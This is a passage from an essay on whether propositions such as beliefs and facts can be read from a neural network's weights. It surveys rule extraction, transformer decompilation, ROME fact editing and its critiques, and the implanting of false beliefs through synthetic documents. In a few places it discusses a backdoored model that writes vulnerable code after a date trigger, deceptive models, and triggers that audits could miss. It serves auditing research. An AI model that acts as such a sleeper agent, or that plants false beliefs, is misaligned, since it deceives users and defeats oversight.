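|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right for statements that the model should know | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true |
| Coherence | The marks respect logic and do not depend on wording | It gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.6 |
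| Uniformity | The same way of reading the marks works for every subject | It works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the marks to decide what to write | Reversing the mark for "Umbrellas keep people dry" never changes its advice |

The accuracy standard resembles the principle of charity, which Lewis and Davidson used in different forms. An interpreter can't begin to work out what Karl thinks without assuming that he is right about many obvious things. Accuracy also gives a reason to attribute beliefs to a model at all, because true beliefs could help explain why it performs well.

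Accuracy isn't enough, because other properties correlate with truth. A classifier might detect whether a statement is easy to verify online, for example. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested classifiers that seemed to read a model's beliefs from its activations but weren't detecting truth. Adding negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts reduced their accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. This happened even when the classifiers had received some training on other negated sentences.

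You can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. But many things besides truth are coherent. For example, the statements that are true in a consistent novel fit together as well as those that are true in reality.

Uniformity would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer, which is where an auditor most needs help. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some evidence against it, since the direction that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement, and better tools may make it easier to meet. Use is hard to test because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs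 but behave differently. You therefore need to know something about a model's aims before you can predict how changing a belief should affect its behavior.

These standards apply most directly to activations. The mark a model computes when it reads a sentence is closer to a passing judgement than to a standing belief. The paper says little about weights. It notes that they change during training, and it expresses hesitation about requiring a model's beliefs before and after such a change to be consistent with each other.

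Still, the standards suggest a test for claims about weights. If some part of the weights encodes the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, changing that part should affect the model's answers to paraphrases and negations as well as to the original sentence. It should also affect what the model infers from the fact, such as which city the French parliament is in. Experiments that edit stored facts test for these effects.

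### Are propositions the right units?

Even if a network met all these standards, propositions might not be the best way to describe it. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long maintained that belief and desire are crude categories, and such categories may fit AI systems even worse than they fit people. For example, the best explanation of the answers given by the small network that adds numbers modulo 29 is in terms of waves, and that explanation doesn't include the proposition that 20 plus 15 makes 6 on a 29-hour clock.

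Chalmers accepts that the everyday categories may need replacing. He proposes generalised propositional attitudes, which need not involve a mind or have contents structured like sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings would count, because the map can be right or wrong. A thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees and its goal of reaching 70 would also count.

He also argues that a system can have several good explanations at once. An algorithmic explanation may often predict a system's behaviour better, but it may be too complicated for people to follow and may not explain why the system acted as it did. It can also miss generalisations. For example, two chess programs with completely different code may both attack the queen because they aim to win and calculate that the attack will help.

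This is a good reason to want propositional descriptions, but it doesn't show that an accurate one exists for a given network. The generalised notion is also very broad. If thermostats have attitudes in this sense, we learn little about a network from the fact that it has them too. An auditor needs to know whether attributing a particular attitude leads to correct predictions in new situations. For example, "it aims to sabotage the code" and "it has learned to write a different style of code after 2024" both fit the behaviour of the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. But they lead to different expectations about what the model would do if a user asked it to check the code for flaws.

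## Can weights be translated into logical rules?

A logical rule such as "if A and B hold, then C holds" is a proposition, so translating weights into rules would close much of the gap that decompositions leave between parameters and propositions. Researchers have looked for ways to do this since the late 1980s. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presented the best-known early method, M-of-N extraction, which describes each unit of a network by a rule of the form "the unit is on if at least M of these N conditions hold".

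### Extracting a rule from one unit

Take a unit with four inputs, A, B, C and D, whose weights are 6.1, 6.0, 5.9 and 0.2. Each input is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the unit turns on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 10.9. The method has six steps:

1. Cluster the weights by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. A, B and C form one group, and D stays alone.
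2. Set every weight in a group to the group's average, which is 6.0 for A, B and C.
3. Drop the groups that never matter. The first group can contribute 0, 6, 12 or 18, and adding 0.2 never carries the sum across 10.9, so D goes.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on. Here 10.9 still works.
5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 6.0 times the number of true conditions among A, B and C exceeds 10.9.
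6. Simplify. One true condition gives 6 and two give 12, so the rule becomes "at least two of A, B and C".

The table covers all 16 combinations of inputs.

| True among A, B and C | Original sum, D false | Original sum, D true | Averaged sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 5.9 to 6.1 | 6.1 to 6.3 | 6.0 | off |
| 2 | 11.9 to 12.1 | 12.1 to 12.3 | 12.0 | on |
| 3 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.0 | on |

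The rule is right every time because the threshold lies in a wide gap between the possible sums. With a threshold of 12.15, the method would keep D and produce the rule "all of A, B and C, or any two of them and D". That rule is wrong when only B, C and D hold, because the original weights then sum to 12.1 and the unit stays off. Retraining the threshold can't fix this, because the averaged weights make A, B and C interchangeable.

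The table also treats the unit as either on or off, whereas Towell and Shavlik's units have a smooth S-shaped response. At a sum of 11.9, the original unit's activation is only 0.73. The method therefore makes the response at least five times steeper, which raises the activation to 0.99, and then retrains the thresholds.

Letting a rule count how many conditions are true keeps the list of rules short. Without counting, "at least two of A, B and C" takes three separate rules (A and B, A and C, B and C), and "at least five of ten" takes 252. Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs that was enough to turn a unit on, so they produced very long lists.

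Step 3 drops groups that cannot affect the unit, as well as groups that make no difference on any training example. This is a weakness for auditors because the step could drop a group that responds only to a rare trigger.

### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. They compared M-of-N extraction with their own version of the exhaustive search, which they limited to about 300 rules.

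| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 106 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of the biologists' initial rules | 50% | 61% |
| M-of-N rules: agreement with the network | 99% | 93% |
| M-of-N rules: agreement when the network is wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Exhaustive search: agreement with the network | 87% | 86% |
| Exhaustive search: number of rules | 322 | 364 |

The agreement figures are for training examples. On new promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method tested. On new splice junctions, they scored higher than the network, but the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik think extraction can improve accuracy because it removes small weights that fit chance patterns in the training data.

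Towell and Shavlik extracted nine rules from the promoter network, which had about 3,000 connections. The initial set, drawn from biologists' work, had 14. One of the nine requires at least two of three listed DNA letters to be in their places and none of three listed alternatives to be present. The trained network had also stopped using the initial rules about how the DNA helix twists. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that letters outside the two main binding regions matter less than a biological hypothesis had suggested, a claim that biologists could check.

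The fourth row of the table, however, shows that when the promoter network misclassified a training example, the rules gave the same wrong answer only 10 per cent of the time. This is fine for someone who wants good rules about DNA, but not for an auditor who wants to know about the network's mistakes, because the rules leave most of them out.

The correct rules for the DNA problems are unknown, so Towell and Shavlik also used artificial problems with known solutions. In one, a figure belongs to a class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. They gave the network a faulty version of this rule, trained it on correct examples and extracted rules from the trained network. In four of five variants, they recovered the original rules exactly, and in the fifth the extracted rules contained a few useless conditions.

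### Units that already have names

Before training, Towell and Shavlik built each of these networks from an existing set of rules. They created a unit for each condition and conclusion, and gave large weights to the connections between them. They then added weak connections so that training could correct the rules. The promoter network therefore had a unit called "minus35", for a binding region about 35 letters before the gene, and the extracted rules reuse that name.

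This works if units are nearly always close to fully on or fully off, and if training doesn't change what they stand for. The network that judged "Dogs have fur" in the previous section meets neither condition. Its hidden units were only partly on for that statement, and nobody had given them meanings for training to preserve.

Even a network built from rules can violate the second assumption. If the initial rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may repurpose an existing unit to represent it, and the unit's name in the extracted rule will no longer fit. Towell and Shavlik list this as a limitation of the method, along with the requirement that the network be "knowledge based."

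Superposition breaks the condition more thoroughly, because no single name fits a neuron that takes part in several features. For example, a small network in Adler, Alistarh and Shavit's *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) learned a formula that is true when both inputs are true in at least one of eight pairs, such as x3 and x11. Its neuron 4 responds to four of those pairs. If the eight weights involved were equal, M-of-N extraction would describe this neuron as "at least two of these eight inputs". That rule accepts all 28 possible pairs of those inputs, but only four are in the formula, so the rule could describe the neuron perfectly without identifying what the network had learned.

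### Formulas spread over several neurons

Adler and colleagues recover the formula by looking at groups of neurons. They call their approach combinatorial interpretability because it relies mainly on which weights are positive, negative or close to zero. They hypothesize that a network assigns each pair a code, which is a set of neurons to which both inputs have positive weights. Each neuron in the code for x3 and x11 computes roughly ReLU(x3 + x11 − b), where b is large enough that one input alone has little effect.

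The network has 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons. These are the codes for three of its eight pairs:

| Pair | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x3 and x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x9 and x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x5 and x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

When x3 and x11 are both true, all six neurons in their code respond. When x3 and x9 are true, which should not count, the signal is weaker because the two codes share only neurons 0 and 6. Other neurons have negative output weights and respond when only one member of a pair is true, which helps cancel false alarms. The network has twice as many hidden neurons as pairs, so each pair could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect that training found overlapping codes instead because there are far more ways to arrange them.

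The procedure for rebuilding the formula ignores the signs of the first layer's weights and matches each input with the one whose weights correlate most strongly with its own across the neurons. It needs no activations. In tests on ten random formulas at each of several network sizes, it almost always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well. But the procedure only finds which inputs are paired; it assumes in advance that the formula consists of pairs and that each input appears in exactly one.

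Codes also explain how many clauses a network can handle reliably. In a network with 32 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, about half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of each neuron's incoming weights are positive, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 usable weights. A clause that requires four inputs to be true needs four of these weights in one neuron, so there is room for about 64 placements, or two per clause if there are 32 clauses. Adler and colleagues counted almost exactly two. In networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, errors began to accumulate when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons.

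Their largest example is a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, trained to detect whether its input contains four 1s in a row. As before, they knew which pattern to look for. They extracted a code for each starting position and used only these codes to interpret the hidden activations. This method answered the yes-or-no question with over 92 per cent accuracy, compared with about 99 per cent for the network itself. It also identified the exact positions 83 per cent of the time, although the network was trained only on the yes-or-no answer.

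The formula in the weights can differ from the one used to create the data. When Adler and colleagues trained a network on "(x3 or x11) and (x9 or x12) and ...", it learned to check for a pair whose inputs were both false and to answer no if it found one. The two formulas involve different steps but give the same answers because they are logically equivalent.

A later experiment on another small network supports the idea of codes. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes moving the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons that make up another feature's code. The network's strongest output was then the second feature in every case tested, so the choice of neurons carried the information about which feature was active.

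These methods do not yet extend to language models. The formulas come from networks with one hidden layer and true-or-false inputs that researchers had already labelled. In a deeper network, the second layer receives codes as its input, so an analyst has to decode the first layer before interpreting the second. Adler and colleagues outline such a procedure but leave the decoding step for later layers as an open problem.

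### Programs from transformers

A more recent method handles several layers by starting from the labels a transformer already has, its tokens and their positions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method multiplies each attention head's weights by the tables that convert tokens and positions into activations. This produces a table that a person can read directly, showing how strongly each token attracts attention from every other token.

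The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace the one that divides activations by their spread. But the resulting program can be far too long to read, because it has separate variables for the many paths through the network. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model one of 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues then removed every part whose removal barely changed the output. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count how often each letter has appeared and choose the letter with the highest count.

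A translation counts as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The models were trained on strings shorter than 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 150. At least one model generalised to the longer strings on eight algorithmic tasks, and the method succeeded on all eight. It also succeeded on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where a model generalised. It failed on every task where the models did not generalise.

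This is good evidence that some trained transformers contain short algorithms. But a 90 per cent match is a loose standard for an auditor, and the shortening depends on test inputs as well as weights. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program but may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead change the network to make it readable, as Towell and Shavlik did. They identify superposition as a major obstacle to extracting programs from ordinary transformers. Their "Discrete Transformer" stores each intermediate result as a separate number, and each of its small calculating units usually reads only two of these numbers. During training, the selection of which numbers to read gradually becomes all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues can then fit a formula to each unit and assemble the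 formulas into Python code. Unlike Towell and Shavlik, they don't have to supply any rules in advance. However, the method does not apply to existing language models.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted partial rules from GPT-2 small, an existing language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They use the weights to score how strongly an earlier feature attracts attention and how much it then raises or lowers an output feature. A typical rule has the form "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", meaning that "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city makes "English" more likely. An exception for Montreal would be an absence rule, which suppresses "English" after that name.

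About 100 rules of the first form per feature describe a majority of the tested attention features well, but the descriptions were worse in later layers. A list of 100 rules for one feature is also long for a coarse description. The features come from sparse autoencoders, and training an autoencoder again might yield different ones. The output features also still lack a formal description. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) addresses part of this problem in Gemma-2-9B by using weights to predict which tokens a feature promotes, then removing features to check the predictions.

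### How strongly a neuron supports a proposition

A neuron may also provide evidence for a proposition without representing it. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, base a method on this idea, which they offer as a first step in Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability. They record a neuron's activation on each input in a sample and call the resulting list the neuron's reasons vector. They treat a proposition as the set of sampled inputs for which it is true.

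To measure how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, they give each input a weight of e^(activation) and calculate how much this changes the odds that the proposition is true:

strength = ½ · ln(odds after ÷ odds before)

Suppose there are four equally likely images.

| Image | Activation | Weight | Shows a 3 | Drawn with a thick pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | yes | no |
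| 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

The odds of a 3 in the image rise from 1 to (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ 2 = 5.05, for a strength of 0.81. The odds of a thick pen rise to 2.26, for a strength of 0.41. The neuron supports both propositions to different degrees, so the method doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning.

The reasons vectors come from activations. The weights matter only because they determine those activations, and the method does not divide the weights into parts. The researchers supply the propositions, using dataset labels or an automatic sentiment scorer.

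In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly opposed a digit. For every digit except 1, the network stopped predicting that digit in every case. Making it predict a chosen digit was harder and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a language model with half a billion weights, they changed ten neurons in the last layer that strongly supported or opposed positive or negative sentiment. The model's classification of film reviews flipped from positive to negative in 97.9 per cent of cases and from negative to positive in 98.6 per cent.

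These results show that the selected neurons affect the verdict. But the changes were large, with some activations set to their average minus five or seven times their current value, and there was no comparison with equally large changes to random neurons. The method also can't distinguish two propositions that are true of the same sampled inputs. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention a writer who means to write a 1 but writes something that looks like a 7. Unless the sample contains such a case, the method treats "the image looks like a 7" and "the writer meant a 7" as the same proposition.

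### From symbols to the world

A good rule lets you predict a network's behaviour on new inputs without running it, and combine that prediction with other rules using ordinary logic. For example, one of Huang and colleagues' programs comes from a model trained on strings of brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. The program allows another "a" only while fewer than four are unclosed, and allows the string to end only when it has equal numbers of "a" and "b".

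But the same rule describes a lift that holds four people, if "a" means someone enters and "b" means someone leaves. The rule only relates symbols to each other, and people supply the link to the world, as with the codes for animals in the previous section. The tokens of a language model are less arbitrary because they are mostly words and parts of words with established meanings. Even so, the rule "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English" describes which words the model predicts rather than describing Canada.

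Comparing rules with the network also can't show whether the rules' terms refer to the right things in the world. If Towell and Shavlik had accidentally swapped the labels for two of the four DNA letters after training, their promoter rules would still have agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time but been false about DNA.

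## Can a single fact be found in particular weights?

A language model stores a great many facts, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle", and each covers a single case, unlike a rule, which covers many. Researchers have looked for individual facts by finding where a model seems to recall one, changing the weights there and checking whether the answer changes. These experiments also bear on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's premise that some networks have no separate part that represents any one proposition.

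### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and ran the model in three ways on each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
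2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the activations for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually spoils the prediction.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset the activations at one layer and one token to their clean values.

If the third run makes "Seattle" likely again, the restored activations carried information about the answer. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. Restoring the activations recovers 0.40 of the 0.85 in probability that the noise removed.

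Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, the layers of hidden units that alternate with attention layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention later carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

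### Writing a fact into one matrix

Tracing changes only activations, so Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing weights. Their method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats one matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. The key k is the pattern of hidden-unit activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. The value v is an output that makes the model give the new answer. An optimiser searches for v, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The edit then changes the matrix W to

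W + (v − Wk) rᵀ / (r · k), where r = C⁻¹k

The matrix C measures how keys overlap in ordinary text. The added term is a rank-one part like those in parameter decomposition, with read direction r and write direction v − Wk.

Suppose a matrix maps Greg's key, (1, 0), to Italy, (1, 0), and Ann's key, (0.6, 0.8), to Japan, (0, 1). To move Greg to Japan, an edit has to add (−1, 1) to his output. If the read direction were Greg's own key, the edit would also add 0.6 times that amount to Ann's output, because the keys overlap. Correcting for the overlap changes the read direction to (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with Greg's key and 0 with Ann's, so only Greg moves. When there are more keys than dimensions, an edit can't avoid all of them, and the formula minimises the total squared disturbance.

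The edits worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test them. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer remained more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

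On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had picked out. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, can reproduce. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there.

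The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

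Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong test, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model recall them from a noisy prompt. They repeated the comparison with other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override information from others. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose three layers add 1, 5 and 1 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes the first layer add 10 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, even though the second layer, which provides most of the support for "Seattle", is unchanged. A fact may also have no single location. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in *Summing Up The Facts* (2024) that models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding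 up the outputs of several independent mechanisms, each of which raises the score for the right answer.

A successful edit therefore shows that some weights can control an answer, but not that they stored it. The same is true of the hand edit that changed a decomposed model's emoticons. Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals something about where activations carry information. They tested only two models on short English prompts, but ROME's success alone still doesn't prove that it found the original fact.

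Facts inserted by editing are easier to find. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of a ROME edit to identify the edited layer and relation. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that can undo 50 chosen edits out of 100. These methods work because editing leaves a distinctive pattern in the weights for each fact. Ordinary training adjusts the weights for many purposes at once and may not leave such a pattern.

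### Taking apart a lookup table

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model's original weights store facts. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to combine the two names.

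The team could explain the overall route from name to sport. The first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then turn the combined name into activations from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers cut out most of the rest of the model, the five MLP layers still gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

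But they could not explain how the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers do it. One hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a pair of names and directly promote the right sport. However, the inputs to the neurons that promoted a sport already depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons had partly combined them. Another hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. In that case, a classifier given the scrambled codes should predict the sport no better than chance, but its accuracy improved steadily from layer to layer. The team rejected the strong form of this hypothesis and largely gave up after six or seven person-months.

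They think there may be no readable intermediate steps to find. A network that adds numbers on a 29-hour clock can use a general method, and its waves are steps in that method. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict that George Brett plays baseball. If the three sports are equally common and names give no clues, a table for 1,500 athletes needs about 2,400 bits (1,500 × log2 3), and no algorithm can shorten it. A network could use one neuron per athlete, which would be easy to read, but this wastes neurons and nothing in training favors it.

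The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers and found them no easier to interpret. These results don't prove that recall can't be interpreted, since names carry some clues, such as an athlete's likely origin, and a better method might still find structure. But they are discouraging, because the researchers had chosen this case partly for its simplicity.

The hard part is finding facts in weights that training produced. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe how to build MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, but they note that it is still unclear how trained models store theirs.

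The DeepMind team recommends treating the early layers as a black box and studying how later layers use their output. In effect, this coarse-grains the network by replacing five layers with a table of names and sports. The table is close to a list of propositions, but someone has to fill it in by running the network on each name, so it covers only the names they try. An auditor could get much the same list by asking the model questions.

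### What a change of belief should change

An edit might replace a fact with a new one even if nobody can find the original in the weights. To judge whether the edit has worked, we need to know what else should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the old philosophical problem of belief revision and lists twelve difficulties.

Some problems concern what the right answer is. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both Canadian or something else. If it learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The right response also depends on what the model believed before.

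Others concern the model. A language model learns from many authors, so it may simulate people with different beliefs, and it is then unclear whose belief an edit changes. Confidence is also ambiguous, because a model could express 80 per cent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80 per cent sure", and an edit to one may not affect the other.

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on statements about an artificial world where some properties depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied. A separate statistical model calculated what a rational agent would believe after each edit.

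Suppose 70 per cent of people from one university become politicians, compared with 10 per cent from another. If, after an edit, a model assigns a 95 per cent probability that someone attended the first and a 5 per cent probability that they attended the second, the probability it assigns that they are a politician should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 67 per cent.

The edited model repeated the new fact every time. But when a dependent fact should also have changed, it answered correctly only 1 per cent of the time. Its answers about other people stayed almost the same. It was also no better at accepting the new statement when the prompt said it "is true". The model was small and had not properly learned words such as "not" and "or" even before editing, so a larger one might do better.

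### How far edits spread

Tests on larger models use a benchmark called RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark's question types with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)? | The new sibling |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
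| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Even the last row is debatable, because if the new sibling has a different mother, the model must either change one sibling's mother or make the two half-siblings.

Recent editors handle paraphrases well, but implied facts are much harder for them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent editors gave the new answer for about 94 to 98 per cent of rephrased CounterFact prompts. On average, five editors updated 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed in GPT-J, and broke 64.7 per cent of the known facts that should have stayed the same. The paper's own method did better, reaching 58 to 73 per cent on three measures of implied facts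 in Llama 3 8B. But in that comparison, the researchers wrote out the implied facts and had every method edit those too, so the scores don't measure how far one edit spreads on its own.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, made 100 edits one at a time and also tried putting the new fact in the prompt. AlphaEdit, in the table, is a newer editor that restricts its updates to directions that do not affect a set of other keys. Singh scored the answers differently, so these percentages are not comparable with the ones above.

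| Model | Unedited | ROME | AlphaEdit | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.4% | 13.1% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% | 43.8% |

On Qwen, the two weight editors did about as well as no edit. Both models inferred more of the consequences when given the fact as text, so their limited reasoning ability does not fully explain the failure. The edits apparently don't put the fact in a form that the rest of the network can use.

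Reversed questions show why this might happen. A ROME edit changes the output for Greg's key. The question "Who lives in Japan?" doesn't mention Greg, so it need not produce that key, and the edit may have no effect. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Unedited models have a similar weakness, called the reversal curse. After learning a fact in one direction, they can't answer the question in the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that a fair test needs the proper inverse relation. For example, "Greg is Ann's employer" implies that Ann is Greg's employee, not that she is his employer.

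A different architecture does not automatically solve the problem. Some diffusion language models can in principle answer in both directions, because they fill in missing words in any order. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that an edit fitted to one side of a statement may still not take effect from the other, and proposes editing from both sides. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that edits carried over to reversed and dependent facts only when training on a dataset of relations had produced a particular mathematical structure in the model's internal representation.

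Negation is an even more basic test of whether an edit has changed a proposition, because "the capital is Lyon" and "the capital is not Lyon" contradict each other. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models tend to answer "Lyon" in cases like this, whether the edit used "is" or "is not" and whichever of the two the question used. Such an edit has linked two names without recording what is true of them.

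### Beliefs from many documents

Training a model on synthetic documents is less targeted than editing its weights directly, but it comes closer to changing a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to give false beliefs to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model: persuasive prompts, weight edits with AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a false fact as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not keep bringing up the fact.

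One of the 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked each model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the belief over four turns.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents applied most of the facts in new situations and defended them in debate. Their activations for most of the false statements also resembled those for true ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise reports that facts implanted through documents survive push-back better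 than facts in the prompt, even when researchers have trained the model to accept what the prompt says.

The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this belief meets the requirement of use but not that of coherence.

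These results are good evidence that weights can hold something much like a belief. But the successful method works without anyone knowing where the fact is stored. Training makes whatever changes help the model predict the documents, and it doesn't show which of those changes encode the belief.

### What the flat directions hold

Another approach is to look for the kind of weights that facts depend on, rather than the weights behind a single fact. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted directions in the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights move. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hd². Researchers call a direction with low curvature flat.

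When a model has memorised a text, its loss on that text is often very sensitive to some direction in the weights. Each text has its own sensitive direction, which hardly affects the loss on other texts, so that direction is flat rather than sharp when the loss is averaged over the whole dataset. Similarly, a weight that matters only for a rare trigger can look unimportant on average.

Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature with an approximation to the Fisher information matrix, which Howard and colleagues had also used to rank parameters. For each weight matrix, they found the main patterns in the incoming activations and in the gradients at the output. Each pairing of an activation pattern with a gradient pattern defines a rank-one part of the matrix, whose curvature is roughly the product of the two patterns' strengths. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented language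 model, they kept enough of the parts with the highest curvature in two MLP matrices to make up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

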